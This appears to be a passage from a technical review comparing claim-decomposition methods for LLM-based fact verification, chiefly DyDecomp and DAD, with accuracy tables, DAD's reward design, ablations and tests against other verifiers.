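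The paper reports average gains of 0.07 in confidence and 0.12 in accuracy over four fixed ways of splitting, but the accuracy figure covers only claims from PerplexityAI. The table averages the published accuracies across the three prompts that Lu and colleagues used with the Llama verifier.

| Claims | Four fixed methods | DyDecomp |
|---|---|---|
| PerplexityAI, two facts | 34% | 51% |
| PerplexityAI, four facts | 43% | 52% |
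| ChatGPT, two facts | 65% | 63% |
| ChatGPT, four facts | 83% | 64% |

Across all four rows, the average gain is only about one percentage point. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that training can raise the verifier's confidence without raising its accuracy, and they suggest that this happened with ChatGPT's claims because they were too hard for the verifier.

A method could also produce this pattern by accepting more claims, even if its judgement was no better. Several fixed methods scored exactly 83.5% on ChatGPT's four-fact claims and 39.2% on PerplexityAI's, which are probably the scores for rejecting every claim. If so, most of the ChatGPT claims were false and most of the PerplexityAI claims were true, so accepting more claims would lower accuracy on the first group and raise it on the second.

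### Rewarding quality and correct verdicts together

*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* trains the decomposer itself, using correct labels and a separate measure of quality. The method, called DAD, has the model find the checkable part of a sentence, make it understandable alone, list relations such as cause or comparison, and then write subclaims that preserve them. Llama-3.1-405B first wrote about 13,700 examples for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate. Reinforcement learning followed, with a reward that adds three scores between 0 and 1:

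- **Format:** whether a program can read the output.
- **Verdict:** whether the verifier, MiniCheck, reaches the right answer. If *p* is the geometric mean of its scores for the subclaims, and *y* is 1 for a supported sentence and 0 otherwise, this part is 1 − (*p* − *y*)².
- **Quality:** how well each subclaim meets a checklist, according to a larger Llama model.

For subclaim scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, *p* is about 0.62. The verdict score is then 0.86 if the sentence is supported and 0.61 if it isn't.

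The checklist gives no credit to a subclaim that isn't a single checkable statement. It scores the rest on four weighted criteria: whether a search could find the right evidence (0.40), clear references (0.30), necessary qualifiers (0.15) and the absence of invented content (0.15). A subclaim with an invented detail could therefore still score 0.85. The checklist scores each subclaim separately, so it doesn't measure whether the list as a whole leaves something out.

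The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent with MiniCheck as the verifier. The second column shows results for DAD's prompt on the same Llama model before training.

| Test set | DAD prompt, untrained | VeriScore prompt | DAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PerplexityAI, single sentences | 73.2 | 78.6 | 79.7 |
| PerplexityAI, longer passages | 69.7 | 71.0 | 73.3 |
| ChatGPT, single sentences | 79.7 | 82.3 | 81.7 |
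| ChatGPT, longer passages | 75.9 | 73.7 | 81.6 |
| FELM | 56.3 | 59.6 | 56.4 |
| BingChat | 56.3 | 52.2 | 55.5 |

Training helped on the first four sets, which contain biographies like those used for the reinforcement learning, but made little difference on FELM and BingChat. The two identical figures of 56.3 may be a copying error, because the paper also reports the same figure on both datasets for each of the larger models. But the paper's F1 scores also changed little on these datasets, falling slightly after training.

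Removing parts of the training shows why the quality score matters. When the researchers skipped the imitation stage and rewarded only format and verdicts, not quality, F1 rose from 67.5 to 72.7 on PerplexityAI's single sentences but fell from 68.6 to 64.9 on FELM. The model had learned to split less, which helped MiniCheck on familiar material. The full method reached 73.2 on the single sentences and 67.2 on FELM.

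DAD still left some composite claims whole, and the verifier accepted them on partial evidence. The verdict reward can encourage this during training, because accepting a true composite claim earns the same reward whether the reasons are good or poor. Other errors came from outdated or ambiguous evidence, which better splitting can't fix.

### Tests on whole claims and with other verifiers

A decomposer that learns from one verifier may only be adapting to that verifier's quirks, so it needs testing with another.

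| Remedy | Comparison with whole claims | Verifiers in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Repair by a model | Yes | GPT-4o-mini |
| *CREDENCE* | Yes, but only for the full method | Qwen3-8B |
| Claimify | No | GPT-4o, without human labels for the verdicts |
| HallDetect | Yes, but with different source passages | One entailment model |
| DyDecomp | No | Mainly one Llama model with three prompts |
| DAD | No | MiniCheck, and ClearCheck, which it did not train with |

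DAD did reasonably well with a new verifier, ClearCheck. Its balanced accuracy averaged 66.4%, compared with 62.1% for an untrained Llama model using the same prompt. It did better on four of the six test sets and worse on BingChat and ChatGPT's longer passages. The training therefore seems to have improved the splits themselves, not just their fit with MiniCheck.

The same paper retested DyDecomp, which produced only 1.7 subclaims per input. On BingChat, it accepted 94% of the supported answers but rejected only 8% of the unsupported ones, as one would expect if it gains accuracy through leniency. However, DyDecomp kept its original Llama verifier while DAD used MiniCheck, so the difference in their results can't be attributed to splitting alone.

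An earlier experiment by Hu and colleagues allows a partial comparison between DAD and checking the text unsplit. They ran the same version of MiniCheck on whole answers and found a balanced accuracy of 56.8% on FELM and 52.2% on BingChat. DAD scored slightly lower on FELM (56.4%) and higher on BingChat (55.5%), but the two teams ran separate searches. There is no unsplit baseline for the biographies, where training helped most, so DAD's best results could still be lower than MiniCheck's accuracy on the unsplit text.
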